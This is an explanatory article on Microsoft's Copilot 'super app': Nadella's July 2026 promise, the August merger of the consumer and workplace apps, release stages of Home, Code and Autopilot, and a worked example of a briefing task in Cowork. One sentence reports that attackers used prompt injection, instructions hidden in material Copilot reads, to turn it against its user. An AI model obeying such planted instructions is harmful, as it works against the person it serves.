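# Microsoft's Copilot super app, from the July 2026 announcement to its release

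## What Microsoft confirmed in July 2026

Copilot is Microsoft's brand for its AI assistants. These include a chatbot for the general public, a paid assistant for office workers, a tool for programmers and, more recently, several agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal instead of only answering a question. On 29 July 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors that the company would combine these products into one application, a "super app".

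On Microsoft's quarterly earnings call, Nadella said that "this quarter we will bring these Copilot experiences together" and that the app would include Code and serve both consumers and businesses (Microsoft, 2026). The other experiences were chat, Cowork (an agent that carries out multi-step tasks for a user) and Autopilots (agents that run in the background and act without a new request each time). Later in the call, he referred to a "flagship Super App" for people in various roles. He did not give a price or explain what would happen to the existing apps.

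When Nadella said "this quarter" about the super app, he must have meant the quarter then under way, July to September, because he was describing something still to come. That was the first quarter of Microsoft's fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 July, as the licensing consultancy SAMexpert notes. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Will Soon Release an AI Super App* quotes him as saying "we are bringing" instead of "we will bring", which points to the same months. On an earnings call, "this quarter" usually means the period the company is reporting on, and Nadella mostly used it that way. When he said that Microsoft had introduced Autopilots "this quarter", for example, he meant April to June.

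Much of the press gave a looser date than Nadella's "This quarter". The Next Web's *Microsoft is merging its many Copilots into one AI 'super app'* (2026) put the launch "this year", citing The Verge. 9to5Mac's *Microsoft will launch new 'super app' for Copilot soon* reprinted part of The Verge's article, in which "this year" appears just above Nadella's quote. In Digital Trends' *Microsoft is making a Copilot super app*, Agarwal wrongly wrote that Nadella had shared no date beyond "this year". The quarter ended on 30 September 2026, so that is the deadline for judging whether Microsoft kept to its schedule. Herrera (2026) reported in Fortune's *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents* that the company presented the app on 25 September, although most of the new features were then going only to testers.

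On a call with investors, Nadella gave one example of how he wanted the combination to turn a chat request into software. He had given Copilot a PDF of an analyst's paper on returns on invested capital and asked for a dashboard in Power BI, Microsoft's tool for business charts. By his account, Copilot built a data model in Fabric, Microsoft's data platform, and filled it with current figures from company filings. The code went into GitHub, the Microsoft service where programmers store and share their work, and the finished dashboard appeared as a site in Copilot. An office worker, a data engineer and a programmer could then each open the same work in their usual tool. This is the chief executive's own anecdote, and nobody outside Microsoft could check how well the dashboard worked.

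### The separate products on 29 July

Microsoft sells its workplace Copilot products by the seat, meaning one paid licence per user. Each customer organisation has a tenant, its own separate area within Microsoft's cloud services, where its administrators decide which features staff can use. During a preview, customers try a feature before Microsoft considers it finished; a private preview is open only to customers Microsoft has picked. The Frontier program gives customers early access to Copilot features in preview. A feature reaches general availability when Microsoft releases it to all customers with the right licence.

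The consumer Copilot app was a chatbot for private individuals, with a free version. *Your AI Companion*, an older Microsoft post, described two of its functions beyond conversation. With Actions, a user could ask Copilot in chat to book event tickets or a restaurant table on a website. With Vision, the user could point a phone's camera at something and ask about it. In July the app still had Podcasts, Group Chat and Deep Research, which Microsoft began to withdraw on 18 August, according to *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps* (Herrera, 2026).

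Both consumers and businesses used the other app, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Thurrott's *Satya Nadella Confirms Copilot "Super App" is Coming Soon* recounts that it began as the Office app and was renamed the Microsoft 365 app before Microsoft added the word Copilot. Thurrott's *Microsoft 365 Copilot App Gets a New Design and Performance Improvements* describes a panel on the left that led to search, recent chats, agents and notebooks. Microsoft had redesigned the app only two months before the call. *Introducing a new design for Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a larger box for typing requests, with tools suited to the task below it. A notice to administrators (Microsoft, 2026) also listed a Tasks tab and a single switch for Work IQ, the layer that selects relevant workplace information for the AI model. That rollout ran from May to July, so some organisations had only just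 received the new design when Nadella announced the super app.

"Microsoft 365 Copilot" is also the name of a paid licence, which is easy to confuse with the app. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) lists what each seat included:

- chat, and Copilot inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams
- Work IQ
- two ready-made agents, Researcher and Analyst
- Agent Builder, for making agents of one's own

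Cowork sat inside the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, behind a toggle. TechRadar's *Microsoft makes Copilot Cowork open to everyone* reported that Microsoft first showed it in March 2026 and that it drew on technology from Claude Cowork, a similar product from the AI company Anthropic. Frontier customers could use it from 30 March, and general availability followed on 16 June. The user describes a result, and Cowork works towards it on Microsoft's servers, even with the user's laptop switched off. Among the successes Microsoft chose to publicise, one team compared nearly four thousand files across two versions of a product, and a sales manager received a ranked list of deals at risk, with the follow-up that had lapsed in each. Even after general availability, Cowork was off by default until an administrator enabled it, and Microsoft charged for its use on top of the per-seat fee.

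GitHub Copilot helped programmers write software, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and had its own subscriptions. In June it gained a desktop app for directing several coding agents in parallel, which Microsoft (2026) listed among the announcements from Build, its annual developer conference.

Scout was the newest and least finished of the five. In *Introducing Microsoft Scout*, Microsoft (2026) presented it on 2 June as the first Autopilot, an always-on agent with its own identity in the customer's user directory. It worked across Teams, Outlook, OneDrive and SharePoint, where it could arrange meetings across time zones, gather preparation material, block out time before deadlines and flag stalled decisions. Microsoft built Scout on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and offered it as an experimental release to Frontier organisations and in private preview to a few others.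 It ran on Windows and macOS and was off by default, according to *What is Microsoft Scout?* (Jain, 2026). An organisation had to configure its device-management policies and formally opt in, and each user needed a GitHub Copilot licence.

### From the March reorganisation to the Build conference

Microsoft changed Copilot's leadership before it publicly mentioned a combined app. Until March 2026, separate teams ran the consumer and commercial versions of Copilot. On 17 March, Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman told staff in *Announcing Copilot leadership update* that the two teams would become a single organisation. Suleyman, who ran the company's AI division and had led the consumer product, would concentrate on building models. Jacob Andreou, who had run product and growth in Suleyman's division and had earlier worked at the social media company Snap, became executive vice president for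 Copilot. He would report to Nadella and direct design, product, growth and engineering for both consumers and businesses.

Andreou's authority had limits because three other executives, Ryan Roslansky, Perry Clarke and Charles Lamanna, took charge of the Microsoft 365 apps and the platform underneath Copilot. A super app that works inside Word and Excel would therefore depend on them too. Even so, Andreou came to oversee more than 11,000 people and had already removed redundant versions of Copilot, according to The Next Web's *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot*.

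The plan became public on 29 May, when Herrera (2026) reported it in *Microsoft is building a super app*, citing two anonymous people familiar with the project. They said Microsoft was working under the internal slogan "Delivering one Copilot". The app would connect chat, Cowork, GitHub Copilot and a new function called Autopilot, and Microsoft aimed to launch it by the end of summer. Users might get a toggle between their personal and work accounts, and they would still be able to open the individual Copilots outside the app. The sources warned that the plans could change. Microsoft declined to comment.

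Leaked screenshots followed within days. TestingCatalog (2026) described Code and Cowork tabs next to an Autopilot section, which had appeared in earlier images. The Code tab had the GitHub Copilot logo and let users choose a code repository, schedule recurring jobs and pick a model.

Nadella announced the app in his Build keynote on 2 June, eight weeks before the July headlines about him "confirming" it. He said users would have "Chat, Cowork, and Code all in Copilot" by summer, according to *No Copilot Super App at Microsoft Build, but plenty of agentic fodder* (Foley, 2026). *Microsoft seeks to be AI's center of gravity again* (Herrera, 2026) reported that the app would also include Autopilot. Microsoft did not demonstrate the app, and Foley wondered whether it was not yet stable enough to show. In the July statement, Nadella narrowed the release date from a season to a quarter, which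 has a fixed last day, and mentioned consumers and businesses in the same sentence.

The plan for coding changed, or at least became clearer, over time. Herrera's sources had spoken of GitHub Copilot itself, and the leaked Code tab looked like a programmer's tool. But at Build, Nadella talked about bringing coding to "all knowledge work", which suggests he meant people who do not program for a living. In September Annie Pearl, a vice president for Copilot, told Herrera that the coding feature was for users who are not software engineers, though it shares its technical base with GitHub Copilot. The word "Code" in the July statement therefore does not imply that GitHub Copilot was about to be absorbed into the new app.

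### Why Microsoft wanted one app

In the March memos, Nadella argued that AI products were moving from answering questions and suggesting code to carrying out multi-step tasks. He wanted to turn "a collection of great products" into one integrated system that would be simpler for customers. Suleyman wrote that people at home and at work would both get the full benefit of what the company was building. Neither man mentioned confused customers or disappointing sales, though Nadella came closest with his wish for "more coherent and competitive experiences".

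On the July call, Nadella also gave a commercial reason for the merger. Companies could connect their sales and finance systems to Cowork and bring whole workflows into the super app, which he said "increases usage so it all compounds". Microsoft had by then begun to charge for usage as well as for seats. The company describes the merger as a convenience, but it also earns more per customer when the app moves people from chat to long agent tasks.

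Outside reports gave other explanations, based on different kinds of evidence. Herrera's two sources said that customers disliked moving between Copilot tools and that Microsoft wanted people to see more value in the product. *Microsoft Consolidates AI Leadership Towards a Unified Copilot Vision* (Parker, 2026) supports the first point, reporting that customers had complained of inconsistencies between Copilots. Foley's account suggests they had some reason to be confused. She recalls that Microsoft first presented its Copilots as a single product, although they used different data and had different interfaces, then described them as separate but related, and was now returning to the single-product description.

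In Herrera's own analysis, Microsoft found it hard to form a single idea of what Copilot should be because its consumer and commercial teams were separate. The company's decision to merge the teams fits that account, though the memos are worded more mildly.

Low paid uptake is the explanation supported by figures. *Microsoft Overhauls Copilot Leadership to Drive Enterprise Adoption* (Law, 2026) reports that about 3% of Microsoft 365's business subscribers paid for Copilot in March. In May Herrera put the share below 4.5% of 450 million customers. *Microsoft reshuffles AI leadership, brings new head of Copilot* (Panda, 2026) states as fact that Microsoft combined the teams because of slow adoption. That is a reasonable inference, but the memos do not give this reason. Uptake had also improved by the July call, when Nadella reported more than 30 million paid seats, or roughly one for every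 fifteen of those customers.

Reporters most often gave competition as the reason. Herrera wrote that Microsoft's consumer chatbot had far fewer active users than those of OpenAI and Google, and Foley thought the company needed an answer to two popular coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Microsoft had merged its teams in March and was working on the app by May. OpenAI's intention to combine its products was already known by then and may well have added to the hurry. But the dates don't support the impression, given by some coverage, that Microsoft was imitating the combined app OpenAI released in July, shortly before Nadella spoke.

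Several of the same writers doubted that merging the apps would solve the problem. Thurrott noted how often Microsoft had already redesigned its two Copilot apps and was unsure that it could do better than OpenAI. The Next Web recalled that users had protested against a floating Copilot button in Office until Microsoft let them hide it, and warned that a crowded app could add to their fatigue. It also noted that attackers had already used prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads) to turn Copilot against its user. A flaw of that kind can do more damage once chat, code and autonomous agents share one app.

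## Which parts have been released, and to whom

In August 2026 Microsoft began replacing the consumer Copilot app and the Microsoft 365 Copilot app with a single app. Anyone who used either should have the combined app by now. Its features depend on the account they sign in with, that account's licence and, at work, whether their organisation has joined the Frontier program.

### The August merger

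Microsoft started releasing the app to a small group of users in the week of 13 August, as Herrera reported, and began moving consumer accounts to it on 18 August. In a notice to administrators, Microsoft (2026) scheduled the wider release of the mobile and web versions from mid-August and of the Windows and Mac versions from mid-September. The app took the name "Microsoft Copilot" and a simpler icon. Its web address changed from m365.cloud.microsoft to copilot.cloud.microsoft, and the old address redirects to the new one. A week after publishing the notice, Microsoft revised the timing of the redirect to give customers time to prepare. Organisations on the slower schedule were not due to get it until late September.

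The paid workplace licence kept the name Microsoft 365 Copilot. In late September, Microsoft was still selling smaller firms a licence called Microsoft 365 Copilot Business, according to *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* (Millward, 2026). An employee can therefore have the Copilot app on a laptop without a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, in which case the app offers the basic workplace version, Copilot Chat.

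The merger most affected people who had used the consumer app. Microsoft automatically redirected those who used Copilot in a browser, but those who used it on a phone had to download a new version. Their chats and images carried over, and their files moved to OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service. People who had used both apps with a personal account had their chats and content combined. Those who had the Microsoft 365 Copilot app but no subscription gained Copilot chat at no extra cost. Office workers saw little beyond the new name and icon and some small changes to the navigation. Microsoft warned that some features might be temporarily missing during the rollout.

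A user can sign in to the combined app with a personal account, a work or school account, or both, and move between them with an account switcher. Microsoft keeps the accounts separate, so chats in one do not appear in the other. The background colour differs by account type and is the most visible sign of which one is open. On the web and desktop, the work account also shows the word "Work" under the user's name in the navigation panel and keeps the green shield that already marked protected company data. These cues have mattered more since August, because the same icon now opens both accounts and an employer's security controls apply only to the work account.

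Administrators had little to do when the app's name and address changed. RCPmag's *Microsoft Unifies Copilot Apps for Work, School and Personal Accounts* (2026) reported Microsoft's assurance that nobody needed to prepare, which was nearly right. The new address is on a domain that Microsoft already advised customers to allow through their networks, and existing policies kept working because the app's internal identifier did not change.

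The exception was Recall, a Windows feature that saves snapshots of the screen. Some organisations had set a policy to keep the old Copilot app out of those snapshots. Microsoft warned that the policy would not carry over, so unless an administrator set it again for the new app, Recall could save Copilot conversations that the organisation had meant to exclude.

Microsoft also advised organisations to update the name, icon and address in their training material, and to consider adding a footer with their own branding, which appears only on the work side. Staff whose organisation allows personal accounts in the app can now also sign in to those accounts with Apple or Google credentials. Organisations can still limit personal accounts with Tenant Restrictions, a setting that controls which accounts work on their network.

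### Features withdrawn from the consumer app

Microsoft withdrew Podcasts, Group Chat, Deep Research and Copilot Labs, and removed the animated character Mico from voice conversations, according to its *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*. Podcasts had a fixed end date, while the other features disappeared gradually as Microsoft updated each account.

| Feature | What it did | What users have instead | What happened to existing content |
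|---|---|---|---|
| Podcasts | Made audio programmes with AI | Nothing | Lost, along with shared links, unless the user had downloaded it |
| Group Chat | Let several people share a conversation with Copilot | Nothing | Microsoft gives two different answers |
| Deep Research | Wrote detailed reports | Researcher, for Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers | Saved reports remain |
| Mico in Copilot Voice | Reacted visually while the user spoke | Voice without Mico; Mico as a tutor in Learn Live | Voice conversations remain; Mico's saved colours and looks do not |
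| Copilot Labs | Offered early experiments | Previews elsewhere, including the Frontier program | Lost, including 3D objects and audio clips, unless the user had saved it |

Microsoft's two statements about group chats seem to conflict. In its FAQ, Microsoft says that threads, messages and images "will not carry forward". On its main page about the merger, it says that each group chat will become a one-to-one conversation with Copilot, containing the user's own messages but nothing that other people contributed. Windows Central's *Microsoft begins unified Copilot app rollout* reported the first version on 13 August and RCPmag reported the second on 19 August, which suggests that the plan changed. Microsoft may simply have failed to correct the older page. Users looking for a lost group chat may find their own messages in the ordinary chat history, but other participants' images will be missing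 under either version.

Microsoft also changed its position on exporting podcasts. On 20 July, *Microsoft is retiring Copilot Podcasts* (Endicott, 2026) reported that users would have no way to export the podcasts they had made. By the time the feature closed, Microsoft had told users that they could download podcasts one at a time from the web version, but this helped only those who read the notice before 18 August.

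Deep Research is different because Microsoft kept the function but moved it to a more expensive plan. *Microsoft is Retiring Copilot Deep Research and Podcasts* quotes Microsoft as saying that Premium subscribers could continue with Researcher, the agent that office workers already had. Notebookcheck reported that Premium cost $19.99 a month. A week before Nadella's July call, Endicott (2026) described a pattern in *Microsoft keeps stripping features from free Copilot to push paid subscriptions*, with Deep Research the latest loss after Podcasts and the Whiteboard app for personal accounts. The table above only partly supports this. Deep Research did move to a paid plan, but Podcasts ended for paying customers too, and Group Chat has no paid successor.

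### From the September presentation to Ignite

The August merger gave people a single app with almost nothing new in it. Nadella, Jacob Andreou and Charles Lamanna presented the new parts at Microsoft's headquarters on 23 September, and the company made them public two days later.

Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft debuts new Copilot app*, wrote that the app "now has" three new capabilities: Home, Code and Autopilot (a revised version of Scout). Few customers could use any of them. Millward reported that, as of 29 September, Microsoft expected to give Home to Frontier customers "in the coming weeks" and Code to the same group at the end of the month. Autopilot was about to enter private preview, and Today, a summary of what needs attention in a user's mail, calendar and Teams, would follow in October.

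Herrera reported that Microsoft had no timeline for making most features generally available and that a broad release would depend on how testers rated them. Millward reported, however, that the company expected to make Code broadly available "in the coming weeks".

On 9 October, according to its own list of announcements, Microsoft introduced Office in Copilot, which lets users edit Word, Excel and PowerPoint files without leaving the app. The larger release came on 17 November at Ignite, Microsoft's autumn conference for business customers. In the company's announcement, *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, Jared Spataro (2026) declared Home and Office in Copilot generally available. He again promised general availability for Code "in the coming weeks", the phrase Microsoft had used more than seven weeks earlier. Copilot Managed Runtime, the service that hosts the programs people build with Code,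 did become generally available. Autopilot began to reach Frontier customers on the same day as the Ignite announcement.

A part can be generally available while some of its functions are not. Microsoft's 30 November roundup (2026) listed several additions to Cowork. All customers with the right licence could have it apply their organisation's colours, fonts and tone to a document. Only Frontier customers got the version that divides a complex request among several AI models working in parallel, or the suggestions of tasks to give Cowork. If a user lacks a button that a colleague at another company has, Frontier membership is a likely reason.

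Government customers have a separate timetable. Cowork reached GCC, Microsoft's separate cloud for American public bodies, in November, and Microsoft planned to bring it to the more restricted GCC High in December. In GCC, Cowork uses only OpenAI models that run in Microsoft's government data centres, whereas business customers can also choose Anthropic models.

### Release stages in early December

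Code had not clearly reached general availability by 5 December, and its only reported release that month was another preview. Giret (2026), in *Copilot Code in Windows Copilot App is Now Available in Preview*, reported on 4 December that individual subscribers could try it if they had Microsoft 365 Premium or Pro, lived in the United States or Canada, and belonged to the Windows Insider program, through which volunteers test unfinished versions of Windows. Microsoft had told Herrera in September that Premium and Pro subscribers would get Code through a test program before the end of the year. The preview fulfils that for only a small share of them. The release to organisations may still come in December, since Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) lists it as due that month.

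The licence column below is the least certain because Microsoft rarely states which licence a new Copilot feature needs, as Office Watch complains. Some features that sound included in a subscription turn out to need extra credits or a separate licence.

| Part | Release stage | Date | Licence or membership | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | General availability | 17 November | Chat has a free version; Cowork needs a paid plan and costs extra according to use | Spataro, Herrera |
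| Office in Copilot | General availability | Introduced 9 October, rolled out in November | Microsoft 365 subscription or workplace licence; exact plans unclear | Microsoft, Office Watch |
| Today | Private preview | Due to start in October | An invitation from Microsoft | Millward |
| Workspaces | Frontier, for the newest functions | November; worldwide release due in December | Frontier membership until then | Microsoft |
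| Code, for organisations | Frontier | Due to start at the end of September; general availability due in December | Frontier membership | Millward, Office Watch |
| Code, for individuals | Preview for Windows Insiders in the US and Canada | 4 December | Microsoft 365 Premium or Pro | Giret |
| Autopilot | Frontier | 17 November | Frontier membership; use costs extra | Spataro, Millward |

Spataro described Today as part of Home, but some people with Home may not have it. The last release stage that Microsoft clearly gave for Today was private preview. Workspaces, which are shared areas for a team's ongoing work, grew out of an older feature, Copilot Notebooks. The workspace functions in preview let Copilot suggest a workspace, point out unresolved items and remember a team's preferences.

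Users can check which parts they have against the table. The background colour shows which account is open. Those with a work account also need to know whether their organisation belongs to the Frontier program, which their IT department can tell them. Office Watch gives the same advice to anyone hoping for Autopilot, Workspaces or Code, and suggests that everyone else wait until the option appears on their screen.

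### Office Watch's count

Office Watch, an independent site about Microsoft's office software, counted 215 new features at Microsoft's Ignite conference, of which 76 (35%) were generally available. It worked from the Book of News, Microsoft's official list of announcements, which had 59 entries. An entry often combined one finished feature with several unfinished ones, so Office Watch counted each feature separately and sorted it by release status.

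| Status on 18 November | Features |
|---|---|
| Generally available | 76 |
| Available at extra cost | 8 |
| In preview or limited to the Frontier program | 109 |
| Announced with a later date | 8 |
| Announced without a date | 14 |

By Office Watch's count, customers could use 84 of the 215 features, or 39%, including eight that cost extra. Office Watch explains its method, which is sensible, but someone else could get a different total from the same list by dividing the features differently.

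The 35% figure covers everything Microsoft announced at Ignite, so it doesn't measure how complete the Copilot app is. Of the 76 available features, 51 belong to Azure, GitHub and other platforms for developers and data specialists. The other 25 are spread across Microsoft 365, Copilot, the Dynamics business software and security tools. Office Watch found that very little changed for office workers that week. The practical additions it names are Home and Office in Copilot, both of which Microsoft had announced before.

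### Did Microsoft keep the July promise?

Nadella's promise covered chat, Cowork, Code and Autopilots, for consumers and businesses, and its deadline was 30 September.

By then Microsoft had merged the two apps, at least for the accounts it had already moved, and had introduced a new name. It had also presented the full design, five days before the deadline, but had not released it. Home, the page that brings Chat and Cowork together, was still on its way to testers on 29 September and became generally available on 17 November, so it is fairest to say that Microsoft released the product seven weeks late. Office workers already had chat and Cowork in one app, behind a toggle, but this is weak evidence that Microsoft kept Nadella's promise, because they had had both since June, before he made it.

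Of the four experiences Nadella listed, Chat and Cowork are generally available, while Code and Autopilot are still in preview. Code looks close to general availability. Autopilot has no release date, and there are good reasons to test it for longer, since it acts without waiting for a new request. GitHub Copilot remains separate, and RCPmag noted in August that Microsoft's announcement did not mention it. That should not count against Microsoft here, because Nadella had promised Code, not GitHub Copilot.

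Microsoft did better at covering both consumers and employees. They use the same app, and the company has begun to offer Code to both, but the two groups are far from equal. Businesses got Home, a route to Autopilot through the Frontier program, and several additions to Cowork. Individuals got easier access to their Office files, lost several features, and had to wait until December for a preview of Code in two countries. Herrera reported that individuals will also pay by usage for the most autonomous functions, so Microsoft evidently plans to sell them those functions too.

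### What is left for individuals

This imbalance led some reporters to conclude that Microsoft had given up on consumers. Bloomberg reported that the company was abandoning the race to build a personal chatbot. *Microsoft se retire de la course aux chatbots personnels*, on the French site Developpez.com, made the strongest claim, that Microsoft had officially withdrawn, would concentrate exclusively on businesses and was leaving the mass market to competitors such as OpenAI. On the Israeli site ynet, Kahan (2026) wrote in *מיקרוסופט מרימה ידיים* (roughly, "Microsoft gives up") that the business product was about to absorb the consumer version and that personal features were being pushed aside.

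Individuals can still chat, create images and upload files for free, within limits that depend on available computing capacity. They can also connect their email, calendar and online storage. A Microsoft 365 subscription raises the limits and adds agents and more complex tasks. The voice function remains, and Mico now serves as a tutor.

There is still a good deal of truth in the reports. Microsoft had promoted Copilot to consumers as a companion, and several of the features it withdrew were ones people might use for company or amusement. Annie Pearl, the vice president for Copilot, told Herrera that she wanted the app to become "an all-in-one productivity suite", which is a product for people with work to do, even if some of them do it at home. Herrera's view that Microsoft was aiming its most capable technology at business customers fits the evidence better than a complete withdrawal does.

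The size of the audience helps to explain the choice. Qureshi (2026), in *Microsoft is Killing Popular Copilot Features*, cites outside estimates of 38.5 million monthly users for the consumer Copilot app and about a billion monthly visitors for ChatGPT. The gap is probably too large to be explained by the difference between counting users and counting visitors. Microsoft also had at least 30 million workplace seats that customers paid for, not far short of the consumer app's monthly users.

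Private individuals can still use the free Copilot to ask questions or make pictures. Anyone who relied on it for long research reports now has to pay for Premium or find another tool.

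## Doing a task in Home with Chat, Cowork and Office

Suppose an account manager is meeting a customer on Thursday to discuss renewing a contract. She needs a two-page briefing for herself and a colleague, and a few slides to show the customer. Her work account has a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, so the app can draw on her organisation's emails, files, meetings and chats. She would start in Home.

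Most public information about how Home would handle this job comes from Microsoft. Independent writers have covered the app's features, prices and release dates, but have published little hands-on testing. Microsoft documents some limits, and others follow from its description of the design. Microsoft does not appear to have published the app's error rate on this kind of work.

### When Chat is enough

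Home has a single box for requests, with a toggle between Chat and Cowork. Microsoft recommends Chat for answering questions, exploring ideas, taking actions and writing first drafts, and Cowork for complex jobs with several steps.

The account manager could begin by asking Chat when she last met the customer and what she promised to do. The answer is short, and she can check it against her calendar and email in a minute. According to Annie Pearl in Microsoft's *Home* (2026), both Chat and Cowork can now create editable Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, so the account manager doesn't need Cowork just to get a finished file. If she already knows what should go on each slide, Chat is probably enough.

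Cowork makes more sense than Chat when one part of a job depends on another. Writing the briefing means finding the contract, comparing it with what the customer bought, looking for unresolved complaints and deciding what matters for the renewal. The slides then have to agree with the briefing. In Chat, the user would direct each of these steps, whereas Cowork plans and works through them.

Applied to this meeting, Microsoft's advice comes out roughly like this:

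| Part of the job | Where to start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what she promised at the last meeting | Chat | One question, with an answer she can check quickly |
| Turn her own notes into five slides | Chat | She supplies the content and needs only a draft |
| Compare the contract, sales figures and complaints, then write a briefing and matching slides | Cowork | Several sources, and later steps depend on earlier ones |
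| Prepare a similar briefing before every monthly meeting | Cowork, with an automation | Automations run a Cowork task on a schedule or after a chosen event |

Cowork also costs extra according to use, so it makes sense to settle the small questions in Chat first. Office Watch said in *Microsoft's Copilot Super App* (2026) that pay-per-use billing was a bigger story than the new features.

It is hard to tell from a short Chat answer what Copilot has overlooked. If the answer is that she promised the customer a revised quote, she should open the email Copilot relied on and check whether a later one changed the arrangement.

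### Moving the job to Cowork

She can switch to Cowork with the toggle. Copilot may also show a card recommending Cowork when a request in Chat seems to need more than an answer. If she agrees, Copilot carries over her request and what Microsoft calls the "relevant Chat context", so she does not have to explain the job again.

The word "relevant" means that Copilot chooses what to carry over, and Microsoft does not explain how. If she said early in the chat that the customer must not see other customers' discounts, that condition may not carry over to Cowork. After the switch, she can repeat the most important conditions in one sentence and then check the first draft against them.

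The suggestion to switch can also be poor. Microsoft has given no figures for how often Copilot recommends Cowork for a job that Chat could have done, or fails to recommend Cowork when it would have helped. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the switch. She can decline the suggestion and ask Chat for a smaller piece of the work.

A good request to Cowork would name the customer, the meeting and the period to cover, and say who will read each file. It should also tell Cowork to mark missing information instead of guessing. If her organisation has set up a brand kit, she can name it in the request so the files follow the company's style.

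She may also be able to use Microsoft's more specialised Sales plugin for Cowork, which has 19 skills, or reusable sets of instructions for particular tasks. According to Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026), the skills can produce account briefs, pitch decks and customer business reviews. They draw on Microsoft 365 and on any CRM (customer relationship management) system, where a company records its dealings with customers. Administrators decide which plugins and skills their staff can use.

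Employees can write their own skills and share them with colleagues. The creator remains the skill's owner, and any edit the owner makes reaches everyone who shares the skill, which Microsoft presents as an advantage. A colleague's edit could therefore change the account manager's next briefing even though her request is the same. If the layout or content of a regular briefing changes, she should ask the skill's owner about it before assuming the model caused it.

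Frontier customers may not need to write a request. Below the box, Copilot suggests tasks based on their email, meetings and Teams chats. Microsoft's examples include preparing for the next day's customer call. Cowork starts as soon as the user picks a suggestion. Because Copilot defined the task, the user should check early on that Cowork is preparing for the right meeting and producing what the meeting requires.

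Once the task is running, she can follow and manage it on a Cowork page, where she can also find old tasks. The app keeps Chat and Cowork conversations in one history with search and filters, so she can find both her first questions and the finished briefing there.

### How Work IQ selects the material

Before a model can write about the customer, it needs the right emails and files, which Work IQ selects. Spataro writes that Microsoft 365 holds more than 19.5 exabytes of data across all its customers and gains 90 billion emails every week. One organisation has only a tiny part of this, but still far more than a model could usefully read for one briefing.

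Levert (2026) explains in *Context Is Everything* that Work IQ builds a "semantic understanding" from emails, chats, meetings, documents, people and business systems. Semantic means that it works with meaning as well as exact words, so a search for the customer's renewal can find a message about extending the agreement, even if nobody wrote "renewal". Work IQ keeps each user's existing permissions, so it should not show the account manager a file she could not open herself.

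Those permissions are also one reason a briefing can be incomplete. If the finance team keeps the customer's payment history in a folder she cannot open, Cowork cannot use it for her. A finance manager who made the same request could get a different briefing, and both could accurately summarize what each person is allowed to see.

Cowork can also miss information in systems that the organisation has not connected. Microsoft has narrowed this gap for customers that use its business software. In November, Koesmarno (2026), in *Business Applications in Work IQ is now generally available*, announced that Work IQ could supply information from Dynamics 365, which includes Microsoft's sales and customer service products. A company that uses another CRM system needs a plugin or other connection. Otherwise the briefing may include every email about a complaint but not the support team's record of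 how it ended.

Spataro writes that Work IQ "identifies what you can ignore" and gives "accurate, efficient answers", but he offers no accuracy figure. Microsoft has published some evidence on speed, from a test with developer tools. Developers can use Work IQ in their own agents through tools called fetch, retrieve and ask. Pialorsi's *Work IQ* (2026) introduced the retrieve tool as a way to help agents work with the right information. Microsoft's *Hypercharging Work IQ with Decision APIs* (2026) then tested having a small model choose the tool for each question before the search began. This method was fastest on 12 of 13 questions, with a median time of 5.6 seconds, compared with 22.3 seconds for the ask tool alone. The saving could add up over a long task, but 13 questions are very few, and a fast search can still return the wrong contract.

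An outdated document is harder to notice than a missing one, because the briefing looks complete. Organisations often keep several versions of a price list or contract, and the account manager may have permission to open all of them. In early November, Microsoft gave administrators a partial remedy by letting them mark up to 100 SharePoint sites as authoritative, which Copilot Search then ranks higher. Microsoft mentions only Copilot Search, so Cowork may not prefer these sites.

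She has more control if she creates a project, a place in Home for related chats, tasks and files, because Copilot looks at the material she adds there before the rest of her work data. She could add the signed contract, the latest sales workbook and the notes from the last meeting. But if she forgets to replace an old price list in the project, Copilot will look at it before a newer one stored elsewhere.

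The best check is for her to decide which sources the briefing must include before she reads it. For a renewal, these would be the signed contract, the customer's most recent email and the notes from the last meeting. She can then ask Cowork to list its sources with their dates. If the latest is two months old and she spoke to the customer last week, she knows something is missing, and Cowork can't find out about a phone call that nobody wrote down.

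### How Auto chooses a model

Once Copilot has the request and the material, Auto chooses the model by default, according to Microsoft's description of Home. Spataro writes that Auto chooses models and a level of effort to balance quality, speed and cost. Effort is the amount of computation a model uses for reasoning before it answers. Comparing a contract with a year of orders may need much more of it than moving a date on a slide.

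Users can choose models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, although Cowork drew on Anthropic's technology. In the week before Ignite, Microsoft added OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It also added a fast mode for Claude Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol, intended for difficult, urgent work. An organisation can limit which models its users can choose.

Users can also set the effort themselves. Since August, Cowork's model picker has offered Light, Medium and High, according to a Microsoft notice republished in DeltaPulse's *Microsoft Copilot* (2026). In November, Microsoft began letting Auto adjust the effort within a Cowork task, but only for Frontier customers, so other users have more reason to check the setting before starting a demanding task.

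The new version of Auto uses a model called Microsoft-Decision-1.1 to decide how much effort each step needs. This decision model picks from a fixed set of options instead of writing text. In an example from Microsoft (2026), a customer complains about paying twice for a subscription, and the model only has to choose whether the message should go to billing, technical support or account management. An agent may make hundreds of such choices in one job, and using a large model for all of them would be slow and expensive. Developers who use the decision model directly pay about four cents per million tokens (the word fragments a model reads).

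Microsoft built it on Google's Gemma 4, so a Google model helps direct the work in Cowork, although Spataro lists only OpenAI and Anthropic models for users to choose from.

In Microsoft's own tests, the decision model gave the right answer 78.8% of the time on average, across 102 benchmarks with more than 385,000 questions that the company had kept out of the training data. The benchmarks cover many sorts of decision, so this average doesn't measure how often Auto chooses well inside Copilot, and Microsoft has not published that figure. Many mistakes about effort do little harm, since too much effort on an easy step mainly wastes time and money, but too little effort on the contract comparison would be worse.

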